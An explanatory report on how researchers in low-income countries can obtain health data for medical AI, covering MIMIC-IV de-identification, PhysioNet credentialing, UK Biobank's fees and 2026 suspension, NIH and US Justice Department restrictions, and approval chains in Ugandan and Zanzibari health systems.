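# Access to health data for AI research in low-income countries, and what open public datasets can replace

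## How patient records become research data, and why access is restricted

To build a medical AI program that warns of sepsis or detects an irregular heartbeat, researchers train it on thousands of patient records with known outcomes. Most of these records come from hospitals, which owe their patients confidentiality, so access usually requires a contract, an identity check, a fee or permission from the hospital's management. Researchers at large American universities usually have colleagues and lawyers to handle these requirements, but those in Niger or Malawi may not. Some health data, however, are free for anyone to download.

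These restrictions raise the questions of whom they shut out and how much anyone can learn from the data that remain open. The answers depend on what happens to a patient's record before researchers can download it, because the steps that make a record safer to share also limit what researchers can do with it.

### From the ward to the research file

MIMIC-IV is a database of patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* how they built it. The version they report covers about 181,000 hospital patients, of whom about 51,000 spent time in intensive care.

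A patient record starts as a by-product of care. A nurse charts a blood pressure, a laboratory returns a potassium value, and a clerk codes a diagnosis for the bill. In Boston, these entries go into electronic systems. Where wards keep paper records, someone has to type them in, which severely limits the size of a dataset. The first MIMIC database relied on details transcribed from paper and covered little more than 90 patients, while MIMIC-III, which drew on the hospital's digital systems, covered more than 40,000. Even electronic records need a lot of work. Merchant's *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* explains that hospitals bought their systems for care and administration, so the data are scattered across them and expensive to assemble.

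In the next step, extraction, the MIMIC team copied the hospital's data to servers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), merged the tables, dropped patients under 18 and combined duplicate record numbers. To find out who had died after going home, they also matched patients against the Massachusetts death register. Out of 590,325 people, the software found possible matches for 150,832, and the team accepted 65,805. More than three-quarters of those were exact matches on surname, birth date and social security number. The matching has to happen before names are removed from the file. It also requires a reliable death register and, ideally, a national identity number. A hospital without them may never learn whether its discharged patients survived.

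The next step is de-identification, which means removing or altering details so that a patient is hard to identify. The usual standard is the "Safe Harbor" rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. It covers 18 kinds of identifier, which Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) list in *Assessing the Evolution and Influence of Medical Open Databases on Biomedical Research*. These include names, places smaller than a state, all parts of a date except the year, telephone and record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The hospital must also not know of any way to identify a patient from what is left, a condition people often forget.

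MIMIC-IV replaces each patient's identity with a random number and shifts all of that patient's dates by the same amount, which differs from patient to patient. Someone admitted in March 2012 might appear in the file as admitted in 2150, but the time between events, such as admission and discharge, stays the same. A separate column gives the true period to within three years, which is precise enough to study changes in treatment over a decade but not to follow a cholera outbreak week by week.

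Identifying details are harder to remove from free text, because a doctor's note can mention a patient's brother, village or employer anywhere. Johnson and colleagues ran two detection programs over the notes, blanked out whatever either program flagged, and had people check the results. Such programs can perform poorly on notes unlike those they were developed on. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a neural network, trained on one collection of clinical notes, that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes where dictionary-based tools found 97%. Dictionaries can fail too, since a list of American surnames will miss many Malawian ones. The technology is improving, and Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, reports that replacing the identifying details in clinical text has become very safe with a large enough group of detectors.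 Maier's team used fifteen, including a tagger made for German, and a hospital working in another language would have to find or build its equivalent.

A research file also needs labels, the answers that a model learns to predict. The makers of the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a collection of heart recordings from the 1970s, labelled all of its roughly 109,000 heartbeats. The newest collections are too large to label this way. *From PhysioNet to foundation models* (Clifford, 2026) points to one with over 10 million electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), for which researchers must rely on a single expert's reading or another algorithm's output, including any errors. In MIMIC-IV, the diagnosis labels are billing codes. Trained coders assign up to 39 of them per admission, and Johnson and colleagues warn that the billing department has little reason to rank them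 correctly. A model trained on those codes learns to predict what the hospital charged for, which is close but not identical to what the patient had.

The last step is to release the data. The Boston hospital's ethics board approved sharing MIMIC-IV and waived the requirement for each patient's consent. The files then went to PhysioNet, an online repository run from MIT, whose editors check that a submission contains no identifying information and that people unfamiliar with the data could understand it. A published dataset is not changed, and corrections appear as a new version.

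### Why deleting names does not make a record anonymous

Suppose a hospital serves a district of 200,000 people and releases a file without names but with each patient's sex and full birth date. Ages from 0 to 80 give 80 × 365 = 29,200 possible birth dates, and two sexes make 58,400 combinations, or cells. Pick any resident. Each of the other N − 1 residents has a chance of 1 in 58,400 of landing in the same cell. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/cells)^(N − 1), and for large numbers that is very nearly

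share of people who are unique ≈ exp(−(N − 1) / cells)

Cook, in *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, derives practically the same expression and confirms it by simulation. For the district it gives the following:

| Details in the file | Cells | (N − 1) / cells | Share unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, full birth date | 58,400 | 3.42 | about 3% |
| Sex, full birth date, one of 20 neighbourhoods | 1,168,000 | 0.17 | about 84% |
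| Sex, birth year, one of 20 neighbourhoods | 3,200 | 62.5 | practically none |

Adding one harmless-looking column raises the number of residents who are unique in the data from about 6,500 to nearly 170,000. Reducing the birth date to a year leaves almost nobody unique. This is why Safe Harbor is so strict about dates and places.

The formula wrongly assumes that people are spread evenly over the cells. For a US postal area of average size, Cook's version predicts that 85% of people are unique by sex and birth date, close to the 87% that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census. But Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found 63% using the 2000 census and could not fully explain the difference from Sweeney's estimate. In the district, uneven crowding would probably lower the 84%, since more people would share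 a cell. It would raise the 3%, because there are few people in the cells for the oldest residents. Golle likewise found that exposure is fairly level up to about age 50 and then rises quickly. In a young population the few old patients are the easiest to identify, and PhysioNet requires its contributors to group all ages over 89 together.

To name a person whose details are unique in a file, an attacker needs another source that links those details to a name. In the 1990s Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars and used it to find the hospital records of the state's governor in data from which a state agency had deleted the names. Only six people in Cambridge shared the governor's birth date. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) sets out the general method. According to *Reidentifying Anonymous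 Data* (Schneier, 2013), Sweeney's team later named 241 of about 579 volunteers in a public genome project who had disclosed their postal code, birth date and sex, or 42%. That rate is well below the share of people whose details are unique, but it is far too high for a file that records HIV tests or psychiatric admissions. An attacker doesn't always need to buy a list, because a neighbour or an employer often knows a person's age, street and week in hospital.

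### The tiers of access

Data holders cannot recall a file once others have downloaded it, so they try to control who receives sensitive data. They usually do this through a data use agreement (DUA), a contract that states what the recipient may do with the data. PhysioNet's DUA for its most sensitive records forbids users from trying to identify patients or sharing their access, and requires them to report any identifying details they find. Holders differ in what they require beyond a signature, and their arrangements fall into five tiers.

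| Tier | What the user must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing: anyone can download | MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database |
| Account only | Register and accept a DUA | EchoNext, 100,000 ECGs from a New York hospital |
| Credentialed | Pass checks of identity and training, give a referee, sign a DUA | MIMIC-IV |
| Institution-signed | Have a university, hospital or company accept legal responsibility | UK Biobank, with health and genetic data on half a million volunteers |
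| Secure environment | Analyse the data on the holder's system and take away only results | Patient records of England's National Health Service |

PhysioNet operates the first three. It calls the account-only tier "restricted", a word used elsewhere for any tier that isn't open. It also has a stricter form of credentialed access, in which the hospital that supplied the data must approve each project plan.

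A researcher can, in principle, qualify alone for the tiers in the table up to and including credentialed access. An institution-signed agreement requires an employer with someone authorised to sign it, however competent the researcher is. A secure environment protects patients the most of the five tiers, but researchers need a steady connection to someone else's computers to use it. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for patient confidentiality, defends such environments as a way to do ambitious research without breaking promises to patients.

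The restrictions also apply to whatever researchers build from the data. A team that adds expert annotations to MIMIC-IV must release them under the same agreement as MIMIC-IV. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, every student needs individual access, so a lecturer may not share the files with a class.

One objection to these restrictions is that delaying research also harms people. Ziad Obermeyer, a health researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Merchant that friction often holds research back more than a shortage of ideas or talent, and that slow, expensive access kills the riskiest ideas first. Berkeley is one of the best-connected universities in the world, and the friction is presumably worse in N'Djamena. Access may not become more open, either. MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25* reports that PhysioNet's own team expects some openness to give way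 to privacy and security as the rules on data change.

### From mailed tapes to PhysioNet

In 1975 researchers at MIT and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital started to digitise heart recordings, and by the summer of 1980 they had 48 half-hour recordings on magnetic tape to share. Merchant writes that they expected fewer than a dozen groups to want them but mailed about 100 copies, each duplicated by hand. CD-ROMs followed in 1989, and about 400 went out over the next decade. In 1999, with money from the US National Institutes of Health, the team put the collection online as PhysioNet. By June 2025, on Clifford's count, it held 215 open databases with more than 15 terabytes of data, and over 150 more that required credentials. Clifford notes that the credentialed databases contain much more data than the open ones. PhysioNet now has more than 250,000 registered users in over 180 countries, but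 this total does not measure how many of them work in the poorest countries.

### Which countries count as low-income

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person. For the year to June 2026, low-income countries were those with $1,135 or less, lower-middle-income countries those with up to $4,495, and upper-middle-income countries those with up to $13,935. The 25 low-income countries included Afghanistan, Chad, Malawi, Rwanda, Uganda and Yemen. Several countries often thought of as low-income, including Kenya, Nigeria, Bangladesh and India, were in the lower-middle-income group.

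Medical research mostly uses a broader label, "low- and middle-income countries" (LMICs), which covers the bottom three income groups. In the same year, this included 129 economies, only about one in five of which was low-income. China, Brazil and Thailand are all upper-middle-income, and a country at the top of that group has twelve times the income per person of one at the top of the low-income group. A study can therefore describe its data as coming from LMICs even if it has no patients from a low-income country. For example, the only places outside the United States and Europe on Clifford's list of key ECG databases are China and Brazil.

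The boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. Ethiopia, with well over 100 million people, was temporarily unclassified in that year's list. Togo left the low-income group in July 2026, and the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) identifies the deciding factor as a census that cut Togo's estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its estimated income per person. The new classification did not reflect any change in Togo's hospitals. Income group is therefore a rough guide to whether a hospital has electronic records or a university has a contracts office. It is still a much better guide than "LMIC", a category so broad that a finding from a Chinese teaching hospital can be treated as evidence about a district hospital in Chad.

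## What international databases require of an applicant

Researchers can apply for MIMIC, a database of Boston hospital records, without an institution, because its agreement binds one person and needs no employer's signature. UK Biobank, which holds data from British volunteers, requires an institutional agreement, as does the genetic data that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls. People who write about health AI in poor countries often wrongly include MIMIC among the databases with this requirement, as does FairHealth, a project built on open health datasets. An independent researcher in Lilongwe can therefore apply for MIMIC but not for UK Biobank, though the application may fail if a referee rarely checks email.

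### Applying for MIMIC

Applicants start by opening a PhysioNet account. On its news page (*WFDB Python package version 5.0.0*, 2026), PhysioNet advises them to add an institutional or educational email address and make it their primary one to help their application succeed, but doesn't call this a condition.

They then take a course in research ethics and privacy law from the CITI Program, an American provider of online training. PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions* tell them to select "Massachusetts Institute of Technology Affiliates" from CITI's list of institutions. MIT uses this category for outsiders who need the course to work with data on its servers, so applicants don't need an MIT address. Applicants who find the CITI website without these instructions could easily register as independent learners instead, and would then have to pay. After a short questionnaire, CITI assigns two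 modules, "Data or Specimens Only Research" and "Conflicts of Interest". Applicants must then send PhysioNet a copy of the training report, and PhysioNet warns in two places against sending the certificate instead.

The application form also asks for a referee. According to MIMIC's documentation, students and postdoctoral researchers must name their supervisor. Anyone who doesn't appear on an easily found page of their organisation's website must name someone such as a supervisor or colleague. Applicants may not name themselves. PhysioNet contacts this person and asks applicants to make sure the referee replies promptly.

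Staff then review the application. According to MIMIC's documentation, approval may take several business days, and staff may discard incomplete or frivolous requests without notice. But on June 18, 2026, PhysioNet announced that staffing changes in its research group were likely to cause significant delays and that it was handling applications in the order they arrived. It did not estimate the wait. A research fellow with a three-year contract can work on something else in the meantime, but a master's student in Kampala with one semester for a thesis probably has to choose another dataset. Each student needs individual access, so a lecturer who wants to teach a class of thirty with MIMIC adds thirty applications to the queue.

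After being credentialed, a researcher must still sign a separate agreement on each dataset's page, such as one for MIMIC-IV and another for MIMIC-CXR, the collection of chest X-rays. In November 2026 PhysioNet released a software package with a command that lists the steps a researcher still has to complete for a given dataset.

Getting the files also takes some effort. MIMIC's documentation strongly recommends using a cloud service instead of downloading, but this requires an account with a cloud company, which usually asks for a payment card. Downloads come from PhysioNet's servers, which had become slower by October 2026 because of growing demand. PhysioNet's new package can resume interrupted downloads and fetch single files. PhysioNet also improved its program for reading heart signals and similar recordings, so that reading one 7.4-megabyte MIMIC-IV file now takes 8 requests to the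 server instead of 229. If each request takes half a second, that cuts the time spent on requests from nearly two minutes to four seconds.

### What the researcher promises

Besides the bans on identifying patients and sharing access, PhysioNet's ten-term agreement for MIMIC-IV requires researchers to protect the identity of any institution in the records, keep the data secure, and use them only for lawful scientific research. Researchers must state the general purpose of their work but need not submit a study protocol. If they openly publish their results, they must also put their code in a repository open to other researchers. Either PhysioNet or the researcher can end the agreement at any time, but the researcher's obligations continue after that.

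None of this requires a lawyer or a contracts office, which is a great advantage for researchers whose universities have neither. But the researcher alone is responsible for the data, with no data protection officer to help if a laptop containing the files is lost or stolen.

The ban on sharing access has become harder to interpret since researchers started using large language models to read clinical notes. In September 2025 PhysioNet published guidance saying that the agreement prohibits sending the data to third parties through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another company's model. It strongly recommended running a language model locally. For researchers who use a cloud service anyway, the guidance lists conditions, which are that the provider must not retain the data, train on them or let its staff read them. PhysioNet advises against using a provider whose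 practices a researcher cannot fully verify. The conditions for cloud services don't fit well with the prohibition on APIs, and the agreement itself mentions neither APIs nor language models. PhysioNet says that it cannot check the services and that compliance is the user's responsibility.

Researchers who run a model locally have to pay for the hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it still needs 35 gigabytes, more than most laptops have. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed the same way, needs 4 gigabytes and will run on an ordinary machine, but it makes more mistakes. A commercial service charges by use and needs no expensive hardware. However, companies tend to reserve their strictest no-retention terms for business customers, so a lone researcher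 may have trouble getting them. An institutional affiliation is therefore a big help for work on clinical notes, even though PhysioNet doesn't require one.

### Is MIMIC closed to independent researchers?

PhysioNet's agreement has no line for an employer's signature. MIMIC's documentation includes guidance for people whose organisation doesn't list them, and under the CITI instructions, applicants give an institutional address only "where possible". These provisions suggest that PhysioNet doesn't intend to exclude everyone without an institution.

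Three hypothetical applicants from Malawi would have different chances of getting access. A lecturer at the medical school who has a university email address, a page on its website and a head of department who answers letters from Boston should get access after a wait. A district hospital doctor who uses a private email address and isn't listed on any website can still apply, but needs a colleague who will reply to an unexpected message in English from an American university. The rules don't exclude a self-taught programmer, but one with no supervisor or research colleagues has nobody to name as the contact required on the form.

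MIMIC does not require an institutional agreement, but applicants outside institutions very likely have a harder time getting access. How much harder is difficult to say without approval rates by country and type of email address. The doctor and the programmer need a referee, which a university or a professional society in their own country could provide at almost no cost, whereas removing a formal bar would require PhysioNet and the Boston hospital to change their policy.

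The claim is half true for some other PhysioNet projects. Bridge2AI-Voice is a collection of voice recordings linked to health information. PhysioNet distributes measurements derived from the recordings, but the raw audio is on another platform, and PhysioNet warns that getting it requires institutional sign-off. A researcher without an institution can train a model on the measurements someone else chose to extract, but cannot test whether the audio contains anything more useful.

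### UK Biobank, where the institution signs

UK Biobank first checks the applicant's research institute, according to an annex to a report by its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026). The institute must have a track record of legitimate health research and operate in a country that is not under British, American or EU sanctions. Researchers must belong to a recognised research organisation, and staff run both institutes and researchers through sanctions-checking software. The institute then submits a summary of the project and confirms that it concerns health and is in the public interest. If UK Biobank approves, the institute signs a "Material Transfer Agreement", UK Biobank's version of a DUA, which normally lasts three years and has non-negotiable terms. Afterwards the institute must file annual reports, publish its findings and return its results to UK Biobank.

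This formally bars independent researchers, and it also affects people who do have an employer. A new university in South Sudan may have no track record in health research, and building one without data is hard. Fixed terms spare a small university from having to negotiate, but if a clause conflicts with national law or the university's own rules, nobody can change it. Ethics approval is easier, because UK Biobank's own approval covers the projects and it doesn't require a separate one.

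The fees, as UK Biobank listed them in June 2026, depend on the kind of data. They exclude value-added tax.

| Project | First three years | Each further year |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: questionnaires, physical measurements, linked health records | £3,000 | £1,000 |
| Tier 2: also laboratory tests and genotypes | £6,000 | £2,000 |
| Tier 3: also scans and whole genome sequences | £9,000 | £3,000 |
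| Reduced rate for lower-income countries and students | £500 | £175 |

Each additional institution on a project normally costs another £1,000. According to UK Biobank's *Financial support and credit programmes*, the student rate excludes postdoctoral researchers and anyone in full-time employment. This rules out a full-time hospital doctor who does research in the evenings, unless the doctor's country qualifies.

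The reduced rate of £500 is a small fraction of what a British university pays for the top tier, but it is still a lot of money. Ravelo (2024), in *'World's most comprehensive' health database opens to LMIC researchers*, converts it to $635 and points out that the average monthly salary in some eligible countries is lower. The fee is also more than half of the low-income ceiling of $1,135 per person a year.

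In April 2024, UK Biobank opened a Global Researcher Access Fund, paid for by drug companies, which covers the reduced fee of $635. UK Biobank says the fund pays all application costs for researchers at institutes in eligible countries, who receive the money automatically when they register. When the fund opened, Research Professional News reported that it held between $70,000 and $90,000. That would pay for roughly 110 to 140 projects at the reduced fee. More than 120 countries and territories were eligible, so researchers in Niger share the fund with those in much richer countries. One of the first recipients was a biomedical engineer in Bengaluru, India.

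The application fee is only part of the cost. Since 2024 nearly all researchers have had to analyse the data on UK Biobank's online platform. They pay for computing time, storing their own files and transferring data out, but not for storing UK Biobank's own data, which is roughly 30 petabytes. Everyone receives £40 of credit at the start, which UK Biobank says covers a substantial part of the total for some researchers. Those in eligible lower-income countries can request an initial grant of £1,000 in credit, valid for a year, and then more in steps of £1,000. Amazon gives this programme $500,000 of credits a year, enough for just under 400 initial grants at Ravelo's exchange rate, but early-career researchers from every country can also apply for them. An initial grant should cover a simple statistical analysis, but training an image model on tens of thousands of scans could use it up quickly.

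Few researchers in poorer countries have used UK Biobank. Lauren Carson, its head of research development, told Ravelo in 2024 that fewer than 50 projects had come from LMICs, and Research Professional News reported about 50 in 12 years. UK Biobank says more than 4,000 projects had downloaded its data by mid-2024, which would put the LMIC share at little more than 1%.

UK Biobank must have left China, and perhaps some other countries, out of its count of fewer than 50 projects from LMICs. China is an LMIC, and Ravelo also reports that it had one of the three largest groups of users, along with the United Kingdom and the United States. It could hardly rank that high among thousands of projects with fewer than 50. The count is therefore a better guide to poorer countries than its label suggests, though it doesn't separate Malawi from India.

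The fee was only one of several obstacles that may have kept these numbers low, although Carson said some researchers found even £500 prohibitive. Until 2024 researchers could download most of the data, but this required large disks and a good connection, and they always needed an eligible institute that was willing to sign. If money was the main problem, the number of projects should have risen steeply after the fund started paying. Carson expected the fund to make a big difference, and Research Professional News reported that UK Biobank thought the total could triple. There were about two years to see whether this happened before UK Biobank closed its platform to everyone.

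### The closure of UK Biobank's platform

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese website for second-hand goods. UK Biobank found three listings in all and traced them to projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, a person who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings. The files contained no names, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought them.

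Every hospital involved had signed the agreement. The signatures gave UK Biobank someone to ban, which it did, but they didn't stop a colleague from borrowing a password. The committee also counted about 700 institutions that had failed to confirm, after their contracts ended, that they had deleted old files. An institution's signature is reasonable to require when data are this sensitive, since a university can discipline its staff and an individual may disappear. But these cases suggest that the requirement protects participants too little to justify the burden on outsiders, unless the data holder also controls what leaves the platform.

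UK Biobank suspended access for all researchers on April 23 and expected to restore it in early May, but access was still suspended in the summer. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a message from the chief executive, announced a phased return from September, with six months added to every project. At first, researchers would be unable to download even their own results. Staff would later check a limited number of files by hand, and an automatic system was due by early 2027. Only researchers and institutes that had completed all their training, reports and deletions would regain access, so researchers who have met these requirements may still have to wait for colleagues who have not.

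The September date slipped. On October 22 Collins wrote that an outside security firm had confirmed the platform met the requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the British government and the health service bodies that control the data, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reports in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By November 26 the University of Manchester was inviting existing users to hear about a staged reopening, in *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026). In mid-November UK Biobank was not accepting applications for new projects and hoped to start again in late 2026. Until it does, first-time applicants from Rwanda or anywhere else cannot use the reduced fee or the fund.

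### NIH's controlled-access data

NIH has a similar system for the genetic and health data it holds from American studies, which it calls "controlled-access" data. The best-known collection is the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). The applicant must be a permanent employee of an institution at roughly the level of a professor or senior scientist. Students and postdoctoral researchers can use the data only under such a person's supervision. A signing official, who has legal authority to commit the institution and is registered in NIH's electronic system, must also approve the request. At an American university, this is an administrator who handles such requests routinely. A college in Burundi may have to register with NIH and appoint a signing official before its first application.

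NIH doesn't charge a fee like UK Biobank's, but it raised its security requirements in January 2025. Institutions making new or renewed requests must now attest that the computers holding the data comply with NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information outside government systems. Its roughly one hundred requirements include controlling who can log in, keeping audit logs, training staff, planning for security breaches and restricting physical access to the machines. Institutions outside the US can rely on an equivalent international standard, ISO/IEC 27001.

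NIH accepts an institution's own statement that it meets the security standard, so the university doesn't have to pay an outside auditor. It does need people who can judge whether the statement is true, and it takes a legal risk if they are wrong. Renting a compliant cloud system avoids some of the work but adds a monthly bill. Hardly anyone can meet the NIH standard alone, and a university with one overworked systems administrator will struggle. MIMIC's agreement requires only "reasonable and prudent care" with the security of the files, which a doctor with an encrypted laptop can plausibly provide.

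### The US Justice Department's rule on foreign access

Researchers in some countries cannot get access, whatever paperwork they submit. In April 2025 a US Justice Department rule took effect that restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The government fears that hostile states could use such data for espionage or blackmail. "Bulk" means health data on more than 10,000 Americans or the genomes of more than 100, even if the data is de-identified. MIMIC-IV, which covers 181,000 patients, is far above the limit for health data.

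In July 2025 PhysioNet announced that it was blocking certain controlled-access datasets, which it did not name, for users whose internet address or affiliation is in one of the six countries. The block also applies to "covered persons", a legal term for people and organisations with certain ties to those countries. PhysioNet said the block was not a judgment on the affected users' work. NIH had closed its controlled-access collections to institutions in the same countries in April 2025.

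Of the six countries, only North Korea was low-income in the World Bank's list for the year to June 2026. China, Cuba and Iran were upper-middle-income, Russia was high-income, and Venezuela was unclassified. Very few North Koreans can use the internet, so the rule has little direct effect on low-income countries, the group with the least access. It does affect some of their citizens abroad. For example, a Ugandan doctoral student at a university in Wuhan has a Chinese affiliation and a Chinese internet address, and PhysioNet blocks both.

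Because of sanctions, researchers from seven countries could not use UK Biobank's fund in 2024, according to Ravelo. Two of those countries, Syria and North Korea, were low-income.

### Who has used these databases

Papers based on MIMIC would have no authors in poorer countries if credentialing kept out everyone there. *Diversity and inclusion* (Charpignon, Celi and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of papers on AI in intensive care from 2010 to 2022. One group was 2,307 papers that used MIMIC or eICU, a database with over 200,000 admissions to intensive care units across the United States, and the other was 2,912 papers based on private data that outsiders could not obtain. The study used affiliations and the World Bank's 2022 list to identify authors in low- and middle-income countries.

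The result was 10.1% for MIMIC and eICU and 6.2% for private data. Charpignon and colleagues describe these figures as shares of authors, but their totals only add up if the figures are shares of papers with at least one LMIC author. LMIC researchers made up 6.7% of individual authors on the MIMIC and eICU papers and 3.5% on the private-data papers. They also led more of the MIMIC and eICU work, where 7.9% of papers had a first author in an LMIC, against 4.8% of private-data papers. The difference for last authors was similar. This makes it less likely that the gap comes from American teams adding a foreign colleague as an author.

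One would expect such a gap, because a researcher whose hospital keeps paper charts has no private database to publish from, while MIMIC is available to anyone who passes the checks. But missing data weaken the comparison. By the study's own counts, more than a third of the MIMIC and eICU papers lacked complete information on the authors' countries, compared with about 7% of the private-data papers. Charpignon and colleagues recalculated the shares under two extreme assumptions. If none of the papers with missing information had an LMIC author, the share for MIMIC and eICU falls to 6.5% and the difference is no longer statistically significant. If all of them did, the shares become 42% for MIMIC and eICU and 17% for private data, a gap several times larger than the one reported.

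The two groups of papers also differ in where they appeared. Three preprint servers, which post papers before peer review and charge nothing, account for 29% of the MIMIC and eICU papers. The private-data papers appeared mainly in journals and conference proceedings, some of which charge high fees. Some of the gap may come from the cost of publishing rather than access to data. Charpignon and colleagues acknowledge this and other possible explanations, such as funding and choice of topic, and say that showing cause and effect would require another study.

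They also call MIMIC and eICU "open", although both require credentials, so they compared credentialed access with no access. Their results suggest that some researchers in LMICs get through credentialing, which counts against the claim that these databases are closed to them. We cannot tell from these results how many more would take part if PhysioNet dropped the requirement.

The country counts in *Current status and trends in researches based on public intensive care databases* (Li and Du, 2022) can help identify these LMICs. They cover papers up to 2021 from a large index of journal articles, and a paper with authors in several countries counts once for each.

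| Country | Papers using MIMIC or eICU | Income group |
|---|---|---|
| China | 336 | Upper-middle |
| United States | 199 | High |
| England | 37 | High |
| Canada | 26 | High |
| Australia | 19 | High |
| India | 13 | Lower-middle |
| South Korea | 13 | High |
| Germany | 12 | High |
| Italy | 12 | High |
| Singapore | 11 | High |

Li and Du give the total as 456 papers in their abstract and 606 in the text, so China took part in between 55% and 74% of them. This is very hard to reconcile with the 10.1% that Charpignon and colleagues found for all LMICs together. Their study covered only AI papers and included preprints, but that can't plausibly explain such a large difference. Their software most likely missed most of the Chinese papers. If so, the true LMIC share for MIMIC and eICU is much higher than 10.1%, and the published figure mainly reflects countries such as India and Brazil.

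Neither study gives a number for low-income countries, but Li and Du's table shows that any country outside the top ten had at most 11 papers in total up to 2021. Most of the 25 low-income countries probably had none or close to none, since authors in only 48 countries had published anything with these databases. China's lead dates from before July 2025, when PhysioNet began to block some of its datasets there.

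## Getting records from hospitals and ministries in low-income countries

A researcher in Kampala who passes PhysioNet's checks gets records of patients in Boston. Those patients rarely have malaria, and their doctors could order scans and blood tests that many Ugandan wards don't have. To study Ugandan patients, the researcher must ask Ugandan institutions for records, and several have to agree. This can be harder than applying to PhysioNet, which publishes a list of the steps.

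### The chain of approvals

The researcher first has to find out who controls the records. A hospital may hold the paper files while the health ministry runs the electronic system for HIV clinics and a charity maintains the software. Control may be unclear even within one ministry. In Zanzibar, a semi-autonomous part of Tanzania, two units of the health ministry shared responsibility for data, one in charge of technology and the other of health statistics. *Operationalizing health data governance for AI innovation in low-resource government health systems* (Li, Wandella and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff had no formal process and decided case by case who could see which data. Some ministry employees could not get data they needed for their jobs.

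An ethics committee has to read the study plan. For research on old records, its most important decision is whether the researcher must ask every patient for consent. Many former patients have moved, changed their phone number or died, so requiring consent usually ends the study. The Boston hospital's ethics board waived this requirement for MIMIC-IV.

Uganda also has a national body that approves research, the Uganda National Council for Science and Technology. *Exploring Perceptions of Leveraging AI to Improve Outcomes* (King, Oseku and colleagues, 2026) needed approval from the council and from the ethics committee of the Infectious Diseases Institute in Kampala, although it only asked 59 people from several African countries for their views on AI in maternal and reproductive health. A study of patient files also needs permission from whoever holds them, which can mean the ministry, the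 hospital's management or both. Uganda's health ministry issued guidelines on access to health data in 2025, according to *Towards Regulation of App Based Health Data in Africa* (2026), a brief from CIPESA, an internet policy group in Kampala.

Once the researcher has permission, someone at the hospital must still query the database, or fetch paper folders from the archive and type them up, then remove the names and explain the abbreviations.

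Neither King and colleagues nor Li and colleagues timed an application or listed its fees, so this example uses invented figures to show how the delays add up. If five offices take six weeks each, one after another, approval takes 30 weeks, or longer if the hospital wants changes that the ethics committee then has to review. If the researcher also needs 2,000 paper records typed, at 20 minutes each, one typist needs about 667 hours, or 17 working weeks. After 47 weeks the researcher has a file of 2,000 patients, with 60 deaths for training a model if 3% of the patients died.

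### Who gives up, and where

On this schedule, a student would still be waiting for the third office when the semester ended. Students can avoid the wait by joining a project their supervisor has already had approved, but then they have to work with whatever data the supervisor chose to collect.

A start-up is more likely to fail to get records from the hospital. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Data Sharing Related to Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Kaushik, Barcellona and colleagues, 2025), people interviewed in Thailand said that hospitals were reluctant to share data with private companies, partly because the hospitals were unsure what the law allowed. A young company also rarely has its own ethics committee, so it must find a university or hospital whose committee will review its plan. The data use agreement may also be a problem. Zanzibar's template allows only approved people to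 use the data, for one agreed purpose, and forbids them to disclose any information derived from the data without the ministry's permission. A trained model is arguably derived from the data, so a company that signed this agreement would need the ministry's permission to sell its product.

Researchers without a partner inside the hospital may never be able to apply for records. They can't see which records exist, how complete they are or whether anyone has time to extract them, and an ethics committee will probably ask about all of this. Personal contact also matters when requesting the data. *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* (Waithira, Mukaka and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 643 clinical researchers and data professionals, with a focus on low- and middle-income countries. Among those who had used other people's data, about 40% got it by asking the holder directly, while only about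 15% went through a data access committee, a panel that decides on such requests. A direct request presumably works best for people the holder already knows.

### How common the obstacles are

Waithira and colleagues collected survey responses online between April 2021 and November 2022. The 348 respondents who had used shared data rated how much various problems had affected their planned analyses.

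| Problem in getting access | Had encountered it | Moderate or high impact |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear process | 79% | 39% |
| Excessive bureaucracy | 76% | 37% |
| Slow reply or none | 69% | 35% |
| Refusal | 57% | 27% |
| Prohibitive cost | 52% | 27% |

More people had trouble with an unclear process than with cost. Data holders could fix much of the confusion by publishing instructions on whom to ask and what to send, which is far cheaper than buying computers or waiving fees. Refusal was less common than delay, but 15% of users said it had a high impact, the largest share for any problem in the table.

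We can learn little about low-income countries from the survey, because only 26 of the 643 respondents worked for an institution in one. Nine of the 26 (35%) had used shared data, compared with 49% of respondents in lower-middle-income countries, 59% in upper-middle-income countries and 60% in high-income countries. Even if the 26 were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 54%. The sample wasn't random, because Waithira and colleagues recruited through conferences, professional networks and social media.

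Respondents rated their experience with data of every kind, so the percentages don't measure what happens when someone asks a hospital in Malawi for its records. Only data users rated the problems, so the percentages also leave out people who never got any data. Of the 295 non-users, 12.5% said they had found data but couldn't get access.

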